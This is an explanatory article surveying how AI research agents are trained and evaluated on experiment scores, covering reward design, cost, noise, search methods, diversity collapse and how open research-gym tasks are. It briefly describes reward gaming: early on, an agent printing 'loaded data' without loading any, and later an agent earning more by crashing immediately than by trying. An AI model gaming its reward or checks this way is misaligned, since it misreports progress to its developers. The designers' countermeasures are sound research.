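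Partial credit can distinguish programs that fail immediately from those that fail later. Yang and colleagues gave −10 to a program that failed immediately and added 0.1 for each stage a program completed, such as loading the data or training the model. A second copy of the language model, which they did not train, inserted the print statements that recorded these stages. If the agent had written them itself, it could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading any. Most valid scores lay between −1 and 1, so a crash still lowered the reward far more than any difference in quality did.

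Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, put more weight on quality. Their reward adds up fixed amounts:

- up to 0.1 for using the required reasoning format
- 0.3 for a valid submission
- 0.1 for beating the median score
- 0.2 more for a bronze-medal score, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold

A well-formatted rollout earns a reward of 0.1 if it crashes, 0.4 if it submits something valid and 1.0 if it reaches gold. Moving from a valid submission to gold therefore adds twice as much reward as moving from a crash to a valid submission. Because the steps are coarse, an agent that improves a bronze solution without reaching silver earns no extra reward.

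*Frontis-MA1* changed the advantage formula instead. Its weights grow exponentially with reward, so most of the positive signal goes to the top of the group:

*A* ≈ exp(β*r*) / (average of exp(β*r*) over the other runs) − 1.

The method sets β separately for each group to control how concentrated the weights are. On the eight runs above, with the crash still at 0, it gives the best idea an advantage of 9.6, the ordinary ideas −0.5 and the crash −1. No run can fall below −1, so a crash can't dominate the update. The method suits a search for one excellent solution better than GRPO's formula does, but it relies heavily on the top score being genuine.

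### Cost and delay

Rewards are slow to arrive when each one depends on training runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate the execution time for one GRPO training example as

group size × steps per rollout × time per step.

On standard Kaggle tasks, one execution of the agent's code took 196 seconds on average, so a group of eight rollouts with 20 steps each would need up to 8.7 hours of execution. Zhou and colleagues cut the average to 14 seconds by generating artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data points, which reduces the total for the same group to about 38 minutes. However, methods that need a lot of data are unlikely to perform well on tasks this small.

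In the nanoGPT experiment, each update tested 128 ideas in parallel, and each idea trained for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. That comes to 1,024 GPUs at once and roughly 430 GPU-hours per update.

Parallel runs finish at different times, so if the learning algorithm waits for all of them, the slowest run holds up the rest. *Frontis-MA1* let training use each group of results as soon as it was ready, which cut the average training step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8.

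If training doesn't wait for slow experiments to finish, quick ones can dominate the updates. Suppose an agent is equally likely to propose a one-minute program and a ten-minute program. In the time one machine takes to run the slow program, another can run the fast one ten times, so the fast program produces ten times as many updates. Yang and colleagues saw this in a text-classification contest, where the agent settled on a simple model that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored better. They corrected the imbalance by multiplying each update by the time its program took to run.

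### Noise and credit

Two runs of the same script with different random seeds get different scores, and the reward includes that luck. In five-minute training runs of a small language model, Zanolini and Le measured seed noise of 0.038 bits per byte, a form of validation loss. For a comparison that averages *m* runs on each side, the noise is

σ√(2/*m*),

where σ is now the noise of a single run. That gives 0.054 with one run per side and 0.027 with four, so halving the noise takes four times the computation. Repeats compete with new ideas for the same GPUs.

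GRPO can magnify the remaining noise. In the group of eight without a crash, the leader's advantage of 2.65 is the square root of 7 and depends only on the group's size, so a lead of 0.0001 from a lucky seed would get the same advantage as the real lead of 0.011. Such errors partly cancel over many updates, because a different idea gets lucky each time. They don't cancel when the single best of many noisy runs is picked.

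A reward also does not show which part of the work earned it. A rollout may contain dozens of edits and commands, and basic GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the agent wrote. If a rollout includes a pointless detour but ends with a good score, the update reinforces the detour too. *Frontis-MA1* reduces this problem by training on single operations, such as improving one program or repairing a bug, and scoring each result.

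The problem exists even within a single edit. The 3.141 result combined several changes to the architecture, new hyperparameters and a moving average of the model's weights, all measured by a single loss. Any of these may have had no effect or made the result worse. Researchers normally find out with an *ablation*, removing one change and running the experiment again, but that takes at least one more run per change, and changes can depend on each other. Zanolini and Le tested removal on 24 pairs of contributions to a challenge in formal proofs. None of the later proofs worked without the earlier solver's contribution, so there was no score to compare.

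### Fixed time budgets

Most research gyms, including MLGym, limit the length of each training run. Autoresearch allows five minutes and counts a longer run as a failed experiment, according to its rules as reproduced in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026).

A fixed training time favours methods that improve the score early. When Zanolini and Le halved the number of layers in their small language model, its score improved by 0.353 bits per byte, about nine times the seed noise. The smaller model trained faster, so it completed more steps in the five minutes allowed. The gain is real under the rules, but it gives little reason to prefer shallow models in general, because the deeper model might well score better given hours of training. An agent trained on such rewards may learn to favour small models and quick schedules, and to avoid techniques that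 take longer to help.

Developers can instead reward the time a run takes to reach a target. Minimizing this time is the usual goal of the nanoGPT speedrun. However, runs then vary greatly in length, and a run that never reaches the target has no finishing time to reward. Si and colleagues avoided both problems by rewarding the loss after 25 minutes and measuring the time to the target only for the best solution. Prime Intellect counted training steps, so the result doesn't depend on the hardware's speed, but a method can then set a record even if each of its steps takes twice as long.

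A third option is to charge for time. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a price for every second a program runs:

adjusted reward = *r* − ρ*t*,

where *t* is the running time and ρ is an estimate of the reward per second that the agent's best past attempts achieved. A slow program can still win, but only if its extra reward exceeds what the agent could have earned in the same time. At a fixed time budget, a small model trained this way scored 19.2% better on average across Kaggle tasks than one trained on the score alone, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

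Crashes need special treatment here too. Because ρ reflects the agent's best attempts, many other genuine attempts get a negative adjusted reward. A program that fails on its first line gets no reward but uses almost no time, so its adjusted reward is about 0, and the agent could do better by crashing at once than by trying. Tian and Yang therefore count every failed program as having used the full time limit and give it a reward of −10.

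## What agents learn from experiment rewards

Agents can learn from experiment scores through search, imitation or reinforcement learning. Search has worked fairly well so far, and imitation has made small models more competent. An early attempt at reinforcement learning on research ideas mostly taught the model to repeat two easy ones.

### Autoresearch

The simplest kind of search repeatedly edits a single program. Karpathy (2026) built such a loop in *autoresearch* using three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second, `train.py`, contains a small language model and its training code, all of which the agent may change. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

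The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the edit only if the score improves. The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Measuring per byte keeps scores comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. Results from different machines are not comparable, because a faster GPU does more training in five minutes.

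In March 2026, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Kahn reports that the same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The agent had not tuned its changes on that model, so the speed-up is better evidence that they work than the score it was optimizing, although the larger model was still fairly small. The leaderboard for nanochat, whose training code Karpathy simplified for autoresearch, similarly requires an improvement to work at different model depths.

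Such a loop can miss two changes that help only when made together, because each one fails its own test and the agent discards it. Karpathy suggested running many agents in parallel and testing their most promising ideas on larger and larger models.

In May 2026, Prime Intellect tried a much bigger search, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The agents could change only the optimizer, schedules, initial weights and some hyperparameters. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 60 fewer than the human record at the time. By August, the latest human claim was 2,600 steps.

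### From an idea to a score

An autoresearch agent thinks of a change and codes it in one go. Si and colleagues, all at Stanford University, separated the two jobs. One model, the *ideator*, describes an idea in words. An automated system then tests it in three stages:

1. The **implementer** gives the idea and the baseline code to a language model, which writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the baseline files, the model sees the error and can revise it twice. The first version that fits goes forward.
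2. The **scheduler** collects new code at regular intervals, works out what hardware each experiment needs and submits the job.
3. The **worker**, a cluster of GPUs, runs the experiment and uploads the score and logs.

Code that fits the files can still crash when it runs, and even a good idea gets zero reward if the implementer can't write working code for it. An idea's reward therefore depends partly on which model implements it. On one task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did.

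Si and colleagues used this system on two tasks. In the nanoGPT task, the agent tried to lower the loss after 25 minutes of training. In the other, the agent had to improve a GRPO program that fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The metric for this second task was the highest validation accuracy the model reached within a fixed training time, and the baseline scored 48.0%.

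### Evolutionary search

The search ran for ten rounds with each of three models, and each model wrote the code for its own ideas. In the second round, the model produced half of its ideas by combining the strengths of earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, it was given a random sample of all earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The share of combinations grew in later rounds.

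The best solutions compare with human work as follows:

| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to reach the nanoGPT target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best from search | 69.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 19.7 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Best human | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from very different competitors. The 68.8% is the best score in a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same task. The 2.1 minutes is the record in a public contest that had been running since 2024. That record has since fallen. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) started in May 2026 from a contest script that took 80.4 seconds and drew some of its ideas from sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the human record is becoming partly the work of AI.

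Sonnet's best finding, made by the third round, was that a simpler learning rule without GRPO's clipping and importance weights worked better in this set-up. The starter code already offered this rule as an option, and Sonnet then tuned the settings around it. Opus got its best nanoGPT result in the tenth round and was the only model that kept improving with more search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

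The record of earlier results did help. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of search by GPT-5 with an equal number of ideas, up to 240, that GPT-5 generated independently. The search did much better from the second round on.

### Tuning or new algorithms

Si and colleagues had a language model classify every idea as *hyperparameter* or *algorithmic*. A hyperparameter idea changes settings that the baseline already has, and an algorithmic idea needs new code. An algorithmic idea does not have to be original.

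| Task and model | Hyperparameter share | Hyperparameter average / best | Algorithmic average / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (accuracy)** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% / 50.2% | 44.5% / 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 48.4% / 69.4% | 45.0% / 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 44.4% / 50.4% | 46.5% / 61.6% |
| **nanoGPT (loss, lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 / 3.195 | 3.894 / 3.170 |
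| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 / 3.208 | 3.679 / 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 / 3.147 | 3.419 / 3.141 |

On nanoGPT, GPT-5's hyperparameter ideas averaged almost exactly the baseline's loss of 3.255, while its algorithmic ideas did much worse, averaging 3.894. Yet its best result came from an algorithmic idea. An agent should mostly tune hyperparameters if the goal is a good average, but keep trying new algorithms if the goal is one excellent result. Sonnet on the mathematics task is the exception, because its best rule was already an option in the code and so counted as a hyperparameter idea.

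### Imitating successful attempts

Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 as a teacher for much smaller models. They had no large supply of research tasks, so GPT-5 also wrote the tasks. It began with 1,000 topics, such as finding anomalies in tables. For most topics it proposed a task and a dataset, and a program searched Hugging Face for the real dataset closest to the proposed one. This step removed 86 topics.

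GPT-5 then wrote the starter code and evaluator for each of the remaining 914 tasks and attempted each task once. If the attempt caused an error or didn't produce a usable score, GPT-5 either repaired the code using the error log or started over, chosen at random. Always repairing tended to leave it stuck with a flawed design, while always starting over threw away useful work. 555 tasks eventually ran and returned a number, but no person checked whether that number measured anything worthwhile.

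Cai and colleagues kept the roughly 17,000 GPT-5 rollouts on these tasks that passed their score filters and were short enough for the smaller models to process in full. They fine-tuned the smaller models to predict each of GPT-5's comments and commands from everything before it in the rollout. GPT-5 never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, so those tasks supplied no examples.

The trained models did better on MLGym:

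| Qwen3 model | AUP before | AUP after | Reported gain | Typical score ratio, after to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.963 | 5.7% | 1.13 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 9.1% | 1.21 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 5.9% | 1.14 |

Percentage gains in AUP mean little, so the last column converts the difference between the two AUPs into a ratio of scores, which seems to be a more useful measure of improvement. But the averages include the implausible perfect scores on CIFAR-10, and the results vary a lot between evaluation runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.081 and the standard deviation after training was 0.066.

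Before training, the models most often failed by making one useless edit after another until they ran out of steps. After training, they usually escaped these loops, and their most common failure was a submission in the wrong format. They also improved on MLAgentBench, where the largest model's normalised score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, so some of what they had learned applied outside MLGym.

Cai and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, as the teacher. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter students gained about 3%, but an AUP could differ threefold between evaluation runs, so a gain that small can't be distinguished from chance.

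These models learned through imitation to run experiments, fix bugs and keep working. Cai and colleagues point out that imitation doesn't directly train a model to explore or to have original ideas, and they suggest reinforcement learning as the next step.

### Reinforcement learning and diversity collapse

Si and colleagues had already tried reinforcement learning on research ideas. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model much weaker than the ones they used for search. The model received the baseline code and a request to improve it, then reasoned before writing an idea. Their system tested 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for nanoGPT before each GRPO update. Runs that crashed received a reward of 0.

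On mathematics, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 rounds of training, and on nanoGPT it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 rounds. The best reward in each group went up and down with no clear trend.

Fewer crashes could explain most of the rise in the average reward. A nanoGPT idea that only matches the baseline earns 0.307. If 63% of the ideas did that and the rest crashed, the average would be 0.194, and if 80% did, it would be 0.246. So the whole improvement could have come without any better ideas. Si and colleagues convert the two averages into losses of 5.150 and 4.066, but these are reciprocals of average rewards that count crashes as zeros, so they don't measure how well the working ideas performed.

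The model's thinking traces also soon became much shorter, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has tended to make them longer. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest traces ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that long thinking leads to complicated ideas, which are harder to code.

Meanwhile, the ideas became much less varied, a problem called *diversity collapse*. On nanoGPT, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. One replaces RMSNorm, a method of rescaling the numbers inside a network, with a similar method called LayerNorm. The other evaluates a moving average of the model's weights instead of the latest weights.

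Both ideas are reasonable, and a moving average was part of Opus's best recipe. But Opus combined it with several other changes, which a model that proposes little besides these two ideas can't find. The narrowing also compounds, since GRPO can reinforce only the ideas that the model proposes. By the last round, just nine ideas in the group were about anything other than these two.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

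- They added ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt. This brought no significant improvement.
- They paid a bonus for longer output. The thinking traces stopped shrinking, but the reward stopped rising.
- They penalised ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The model kept its variety, but its reward rose about as much as without the penalty.

These trials were stopped early, so a longer run might have turned out better. Counting shared words is also a crude way to compare ideas, because a model can describe the same change in different words.

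### Why the best result matters

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. This suits a chatbot because every user gets a different answer and a bad one does harm. In research, a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, while one good training script can be copied and used indefinitely.

Suppose an agent can choose between two kinds of idea. A safe idea always earns 1 point. A risky idea earns 10 points with a probability of 5% and otherwise earns nothing, so its average is 0.5. Training on the average favours the safe idea. After 50 attempts, though, the best safe idea has still earned 1 point, while the chance that at least one risky idea has earned 10 is

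1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

The argument holds only if attempts take few resources and the agent can recognise the best result. If the scores are noisy, the top result may just be lucky. A company that can afford only one full-scale training run needs an idea that works reliably. The best result matters most in the early stages of research, when there is time to test it again.

### Training for the maximum

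Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed a method around this difference. TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem and returns the best solution it found along the way. Its objective, in the form that *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) gives, is

*J* = (1/β) log E[exp(β*R*)],

where *R* is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts and β controls how much the high rewards count. When β is close to 0, *J* is the average reward. As β grows, *J* approaches the maximum.

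In the example above, the safe idea has *J* = 1 for every β. The risky idea has *J* = 0.82 at β = 0.1, 1.39 at β = 0.2 and 7.0 at β = 1. Training would therefore still favor the safe idea at β = 0.1 but would favor the risky one at β = 0.2.

The right β depends on the problem and the stage of training. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one gives almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts, so that the weights are always about as concentrated as if it ignored half the group and weighted the other half equally. The advantage formula in *Frontis-MA1* follows the same principle.

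TTT-Discover also starts most attempts from an earlier solution. It picks the solution *s* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*) + *c* · *P*(*s*) · √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*(*s*)).

*Q* is the best reward that any attempt starting from *s* has reached, and *P* is larger for solutions that rank higher. *T* is the total number of expansions so far, *n* is how many of them started from *s* or its descendants, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, which favors solutions that the method has expanded less often.

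Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 updates of 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500 per problem. One problem was a contest to write the fastest GPU program for an operation called TriMul. They switched off parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Training objective | Starting point | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |
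| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Favours the maximum | From scratch | 5,274 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| Favours the maximum, fixed β | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Favours the maximum, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Letting the model build on earlier solutions made the biggest difference, and without it no kind of training helped much. With it, training for the average reward added little, but training for the maximum cut the time by another 42%. The experiment by Si and colleagues resembles the second row, since their model was trained for the average reward and started from the same baseline every time. Changing the objective alone might not have been enough to make their training work.

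TTT-Discover also set records on mathematical problems and past programming contests. It did not beat the best humans on a second GPU task. On a biology task, it scored only slightly above OpenEvolve, a search method without training (0.71 against 0.70 on one dataset, 0.73 against 0.71 on the other).

None of these problems involved training a neural network, and most attempts were quick to score. The same number of attempts, 25,600, on the nanoGPT task would take about 85,000 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as the 68 rounds run by Si and colleagues. The trained model has also learned to solve only one problem, and nobody has shown that it does better research on another.

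*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that plain GRPO on individual coding problems worked best after one or two updates and then made the model worse, at every learning rate tested. The paper attributes this to the tasks' frequent rewards, with which the model quickly learns what it can and then becomes too narrow, whereas a hard discovery problem rewards longer exploration. But the experiment also differed from TTT-Discover in other ways: it used 320 attempts in total instead of 25,600, had a different objective and didn't reuse solutions. Any of these differences could be responsible.

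*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests changes, while a separate, frozen model writes the code. Si and colleagues divided the work in the same way, but the newer method also builds on earlier solutions.

### Collapse without training

Diversity collapse also occurs without reinforcement learning. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) found it in loops like autoresearch, where the agent's weights never change. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 spent up to 500 iterations on each of four tasks: training a small language model, tuning a model to follow instructions, tuning another for mathematics, and improving a program of prompts.

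He and colleagues compared the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits and found about as much variety at the end as at the start. But when they grouped the edits by purpose, they found that the number of active groups had fallen by 50% to 70%. On the instruction task, the entropy of the edit types fell from 1.76 to 1.18 between iterations 30 and 300, which is like going from about six equally common types to about three.

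Some narrowing is natural, because an agent that finds a productive approach ought to pursue it. He and colleagues therefore tested the resulting models on other benchmarks that the agent never saw. They also ran a much less intelligent search, which drew edits at random from a list that the language model had written at the start. The table shows the gain on the agent's own metric and then the gain on the other benchmarks, worked out from the ratios in the paper:

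| Task | Ordinary loop | Random edits | Loop with DAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (reduction in loss) | 0.142 → 0.058 | 0.073 → 0.057 | 0.139 → 0.108 |
| Following instructions (points) | 8.9 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 3.3 | 8.8 → 7.0 |
| Mathematics (points) | 11.7 → 4.4 | 5.6 → 4.1 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| Prompts (points) | 9.4 → 4.6 | 5.0 → 4.0 | 9.3 → 7.6 |

The ordinary loop gained about twice as much as the random edits on its own metric, but it was hardly any better on the other benchmarks. Most of the extra gain from adapting to the results therefore didn't carry over. Part of the drop is expected because the other benchmarks test related skills. For example, a model tuned on mathematics word problems also had to answer school science questions.

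The last column shows DAPS, a remedy with three parts. It favours proposals of a type that has been rare among recent edits. It rejects proposals whose meaning is too close to any of the last 200 accepted edits. Every ten iterations, it also checks the program on a separate benchmark and goes back to an earlier version if the two scores have diverged too much.

DAPS uses the benchmarks that supply the second number in each cell, so those numbers overstate its performance. On other benchmarks that no method could use, it kept 74% of its gain on average, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. With only the first two parts of DAPS, which need no extra benchmark, the loop kept 67%. Simply making the language model's output more random had almost no effect.

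He and colleagues think the model starts with a strong preference for familiar edits, such as changes to the learning rate, and that keeping only successful edits strengthens that preference. This would also help explain the Stanford result, where two ideas already made up 40% of the first group.

### A more successful training run

The strongest case for training on experiment scores is *Frontis-MA1*, from July 2026. It combined imitation and reinforcement learning on 5,758 tasks, mostly from Kaggle. The models first imitated 26,259 examples of good programs and useful revisions by stronger models. Reinforcement learning then favoured the best programs in each group. When choosing which earlier program the model should revise next, the method gave priority to programs with high scores, widely varying results from revisions, and little previous use.

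The team tested the models on 22 Kaggle contests, with 12 hours per contest on one consumer GPU. After training, a 35-billion-parameter model won medals in 60.6% of its attempts, up from 39.4% before, using the same search software both times. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 34.9% to 53.0%. With a stronger version of the search software, the larger model reached 71.2%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

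Each attempt counts only the program the search selects at the end, so these gains are in the best result the model could find, not just in its average program. The smaller model was a later version of the one Si and colleagues trained, which suggests that a model of that size can benefit.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because the main comparison is between the original models and models that had gone through both stages. The tasks are also easier in that an agent can win a Kaggle medal by combining known methods well, which takes good judgement and reliable code more than new ideas. The trained 35-billion-parameter model matched or beat the published result on seven of ten tasks from scientific papers, up from five. This is encouraging, but ten tasks is a very small sample.

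### Small models and frontier models

All the models trained in these studies were open models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and the smallest that Cai and colleagues trained had 3 billion. The best search results came from much stronger commercial models, whose weights the researchers could not update. The Stanford comparison between search and reinforcement learning is hard to interpret because the model changed along with the method. Qwen3-30B might also have done badly at search, and a stronger model might have produced better ideas for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

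A stronger model would probably crash less often, so more of its reward would depend on the quality of its ideas, but it might not avoid collapse. In a comparison of three models by He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest, narrowed the most, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 narrowed too. The systems that the agents tried to improve were also small, ranging from the 124-million-parameter nanoGPT model to language models with 3 billion parameters. AI companies could run the same kind of training on their best models with far more computing power, but none of these studies shows what would happen.

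## How open the tasks are

Most makers of research gyms call their tasks "open-ended", but they mean different things by it. Nathani and colleagues use the term for all 13 tasks in MLGym-Bench. Bespoke Labs uses it for 29 tasks in its AutoResearchExam benchmark, in which an agent has 24 hours to raise a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) uses the phrase "open-ended optimization of defined metrics". Some of the people who popularized the idea of open-endedness would consider that phrase a contradiction in terms.

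### Three definitions

Nathani and colleagues call a task open-ended if the research community has not fully solved it and people could still discover several new solutions. Their examples are language modelling, game theory and SAT problems. The definition depends on what people know at the time, so a task stops being open-ended once someone solves it. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect this, so an agent that only adjusts the learning rate may still be working on an open-ended task.

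Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness as a property of a system that keeps producing things, judged by an observer. The products have to be both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after studying the first *t* products. Then:

- The products are novel if, for any fixed *t*, there is always a later product that is harder still to predict.
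- They are learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes a given later one easier to predict, so that ℓ(*t*, *T*) falls as *t* rises.

A program that cycles through the same ten edits fails the first condition, and a machine that prints random digits fails the second because studying its output doesn't help anyone predict the next digit. Whether a system meets the definition can depend on the observer, since an edit that surprises a student may be obvious to an expert. A system can also meet it while pursuing a fixed goal. For example, a Go program whose only goal is to win might keep finding moves that surprise experts and that they can then learn from.

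Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman use "open-ended" to mean a search without a fixed objective. They argue that the steps towards a major discovery often look nothing like the discovery itself, so a search that keeps only what seems closer to the goal will discard them. Their alternative, novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. Suppose a maze has a dead end right next to the exit. A robot rewarded for getting close to the exit will tend to stay in the dead end, while a robot rewarded for reaching new places will leave it and may eventually get out.

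MLGym's language-modelling task is open-ended in the first sense but not in the third, because the agent has to lower the validation loss. Whether the task is open-ended in the second sense depends on what the agent produces. The five models that Nathani and colleagues tested mostly tuned hyperparameters, which an observer would soon have learned to predict.

### Five choices

A gym can leave some decisions to the agent and make others for it. At least five matter.

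The first is the research question. In MLGym, whoever writes the task file sets it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a generator that sets the question when it produces a task from a short configuration file.

Tasks also differ in the methods they permit. In MLGym's 3-SAT task, the agent can read the solver but can write only the rule that picks the next variable. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) is much freer. It takes 48 papers with public code, deletes each paper's contribution from the code, and lets the agent submit any patch to what is left.

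Data and resources can also restrict methods, even when the rules allow any method. In the research competitions that Zhang and colleagues turned into tasks, a solution for product recommendation gets half an hour and 16 GB of memory, and one for learning from a few images gets three and a half hours. An idea that needs a large model doesn't fit within the limits of either task.

The metric may be visible, partly hidden or left to the agent. In AutoResearchExam, agents see their validation scores but not their scores on a private test set. In FrontierML, a set of challenges from the start-up Synthetic Sciences, agents have to devise their own measures of progress, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

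Finally, a researcher decides when the work is done, perhaps because a result is solid enough to publish or an idea isn't worth pursuing. Gyms usually use a threshold or a time limit instead. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the threshold for MLAgentBench is usually a 10% improvement over the baseline.

The time limit can affect whether agents or humans score higher. METR's 2024 *RE-Bench* gave human experts and agents the same seven research-engineering problems, each with a starting solution and one to six H100 GPUs. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. However, the 32-hour human result combines four separate attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do with 32 hours of continuous work.

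In the table below, 0 means the designers or operators make the choice, 1 means the agent has some say, and 2 means the agent is largely free to choose.

| Environment | Question | Methods | Data and resources | Metric | End of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | 0 | 2: any change to one file | 0: fixed data, five minutes per run | 0 | 0: a person stops the loop |
| Prime Intellect's speedrun | 0 | 1: changes within a rulebook | 0: eight GPUs, no internet | 0 | 0: instructions never to stop |
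| MLGym-Bench | 0 | 2: any code, on most tasks | 0: given data and time limits | 0 | 1: submission within 50 steps |
| DiscoGen | 0 | 1: selected parts of an algorithm | 0: given datasets | 0: hidden test datasets | 1: submission within a step limit |
| FrontierCS 2 | 0 | 2: any patch | 0: given code | 0: hidden final tests | 1: patches at any point |
| FrontierML | 0 | 2: any method that fits the challenge | 1: choice of data, 12 hours | 1: own metric, then a hidden one | 1: own judgement within 12 hours |

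The agent doesn't choose the question in any of the six, although some systems outside this group pick their own topics. Most of its freedom is in the methods. The scores shouldn't be added up, because choosing a metric and choosing when to submit are not equally important parts of research.

### Three hard cases from MLGym

In Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two venues. Both would rather meet than miss each other, but they prefer different venues. In MLGym, the agent writes a strategy for 20 rounds against a fixed opponent and may read the opponent's code. The opponent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous round.

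This task has a best answer that a program can calculate. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a strategy needs one decision for the first round and four for each of the other 19, or 77 in all. The program works backwards from round 20, finding the move with the higher expected payoff after each possible outcome of round 19. It then does the same for round 19, adding the expected payoff from round 20 to that of each move, and so on back to the first round. Many different programs could play the resulting strategy, but no program could score higher on average. The game therefore does not seem to meet MLGym's own definition, which requires room for new solutions.

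The top three models all scored about 1.44 in their best attempts and final submissions. Because the opponent is random, the tiny differences between them may well be luck. The models may have reached the maximum score or all found the same imperfect strategy. The human best of 1.667 listed elsewhere suggests the strategy was imperfect, if that figure refers to the same opponent.

Nathani and colleagues plan to add tasks that hide the opponent's code and tasks in which strategies face several opponents in a tournament. If the other entrants could also revise their strategies, the best strategy against them would keep changing.

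Human-built classifiers are already almost perfect on CIFAR-10, so the field can gain only the last fraction of a percentage point, or perhaps learn how to get there within MLGym's 30-minute limit. An agent has more room to improve, because it starts from a weak baseline that can be improved in many ways. But its language model may have been trained on descriptions of the methods behind the best classifiers, and an agent can make a large gain by reusing those methods. The task definition allows both reuse and new discoveries, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish them.

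The language-modelling task is only partly open. People are still finding better ways to train language models, but the starter code is version 8 of the public speedrun script, and later contestants have published many improvements to it. An agent can therefore make a lot of progress with known improvements before it needs to find new ones. The models tested in 2025 all fell well short of the human best, so none of them reached the part of the task that is still open to human researchers.

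These cases suggest that MLGym's definition should also specify a task's starting point. The 2025 tests started agents from weak baselines and measured how well they improved on them. A test can show whether an agent can solve an open problem only if the task starts from the best known method or the test compares the result with that method.

### Research or optimisation?

Some critics hold that a task with a fixed metric is an optimisation problem, however hard it may be. The argument is easy to state formally. If *X* is the set of permitted solutions and *V* is the evaluator, the agent's task is to find

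max *V*(*x*), for *x* in *X*.

People choose both *X* and *V* before the agent starts, which fixes the best solution even if nobody knows what it is. A researcher also has to decide what is worth measuring, notice when a measure is misleading, and switch questions when an unexpected result makes another one more interesting. If an agent in autoresearch finds a change that makes training far more reliable but leaves the loss the same, the rules require it to discard the change.

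Owen and Bye similarly list optimising a defined metric among the things AI can already do, and call end-to-end research projects an obvious gap.

Optimisation is only part of research, but it can still lead to new methods. People have made some of the most important advances in machine learning while trying to raise scores on fixed benchmarks. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, first drew attention with record scores on translation tests. Its inventors chose the problem themselves, but the scores were a large part of their evidence that the design worked.

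Defenders of research gyms also point to the size of *X*. A person tuning six hyperparameters with ten possible values each has a million combinations to try. An agent writing a 100-token edit with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible strings. Most are nonsense, but some are methods that no one has thought of.

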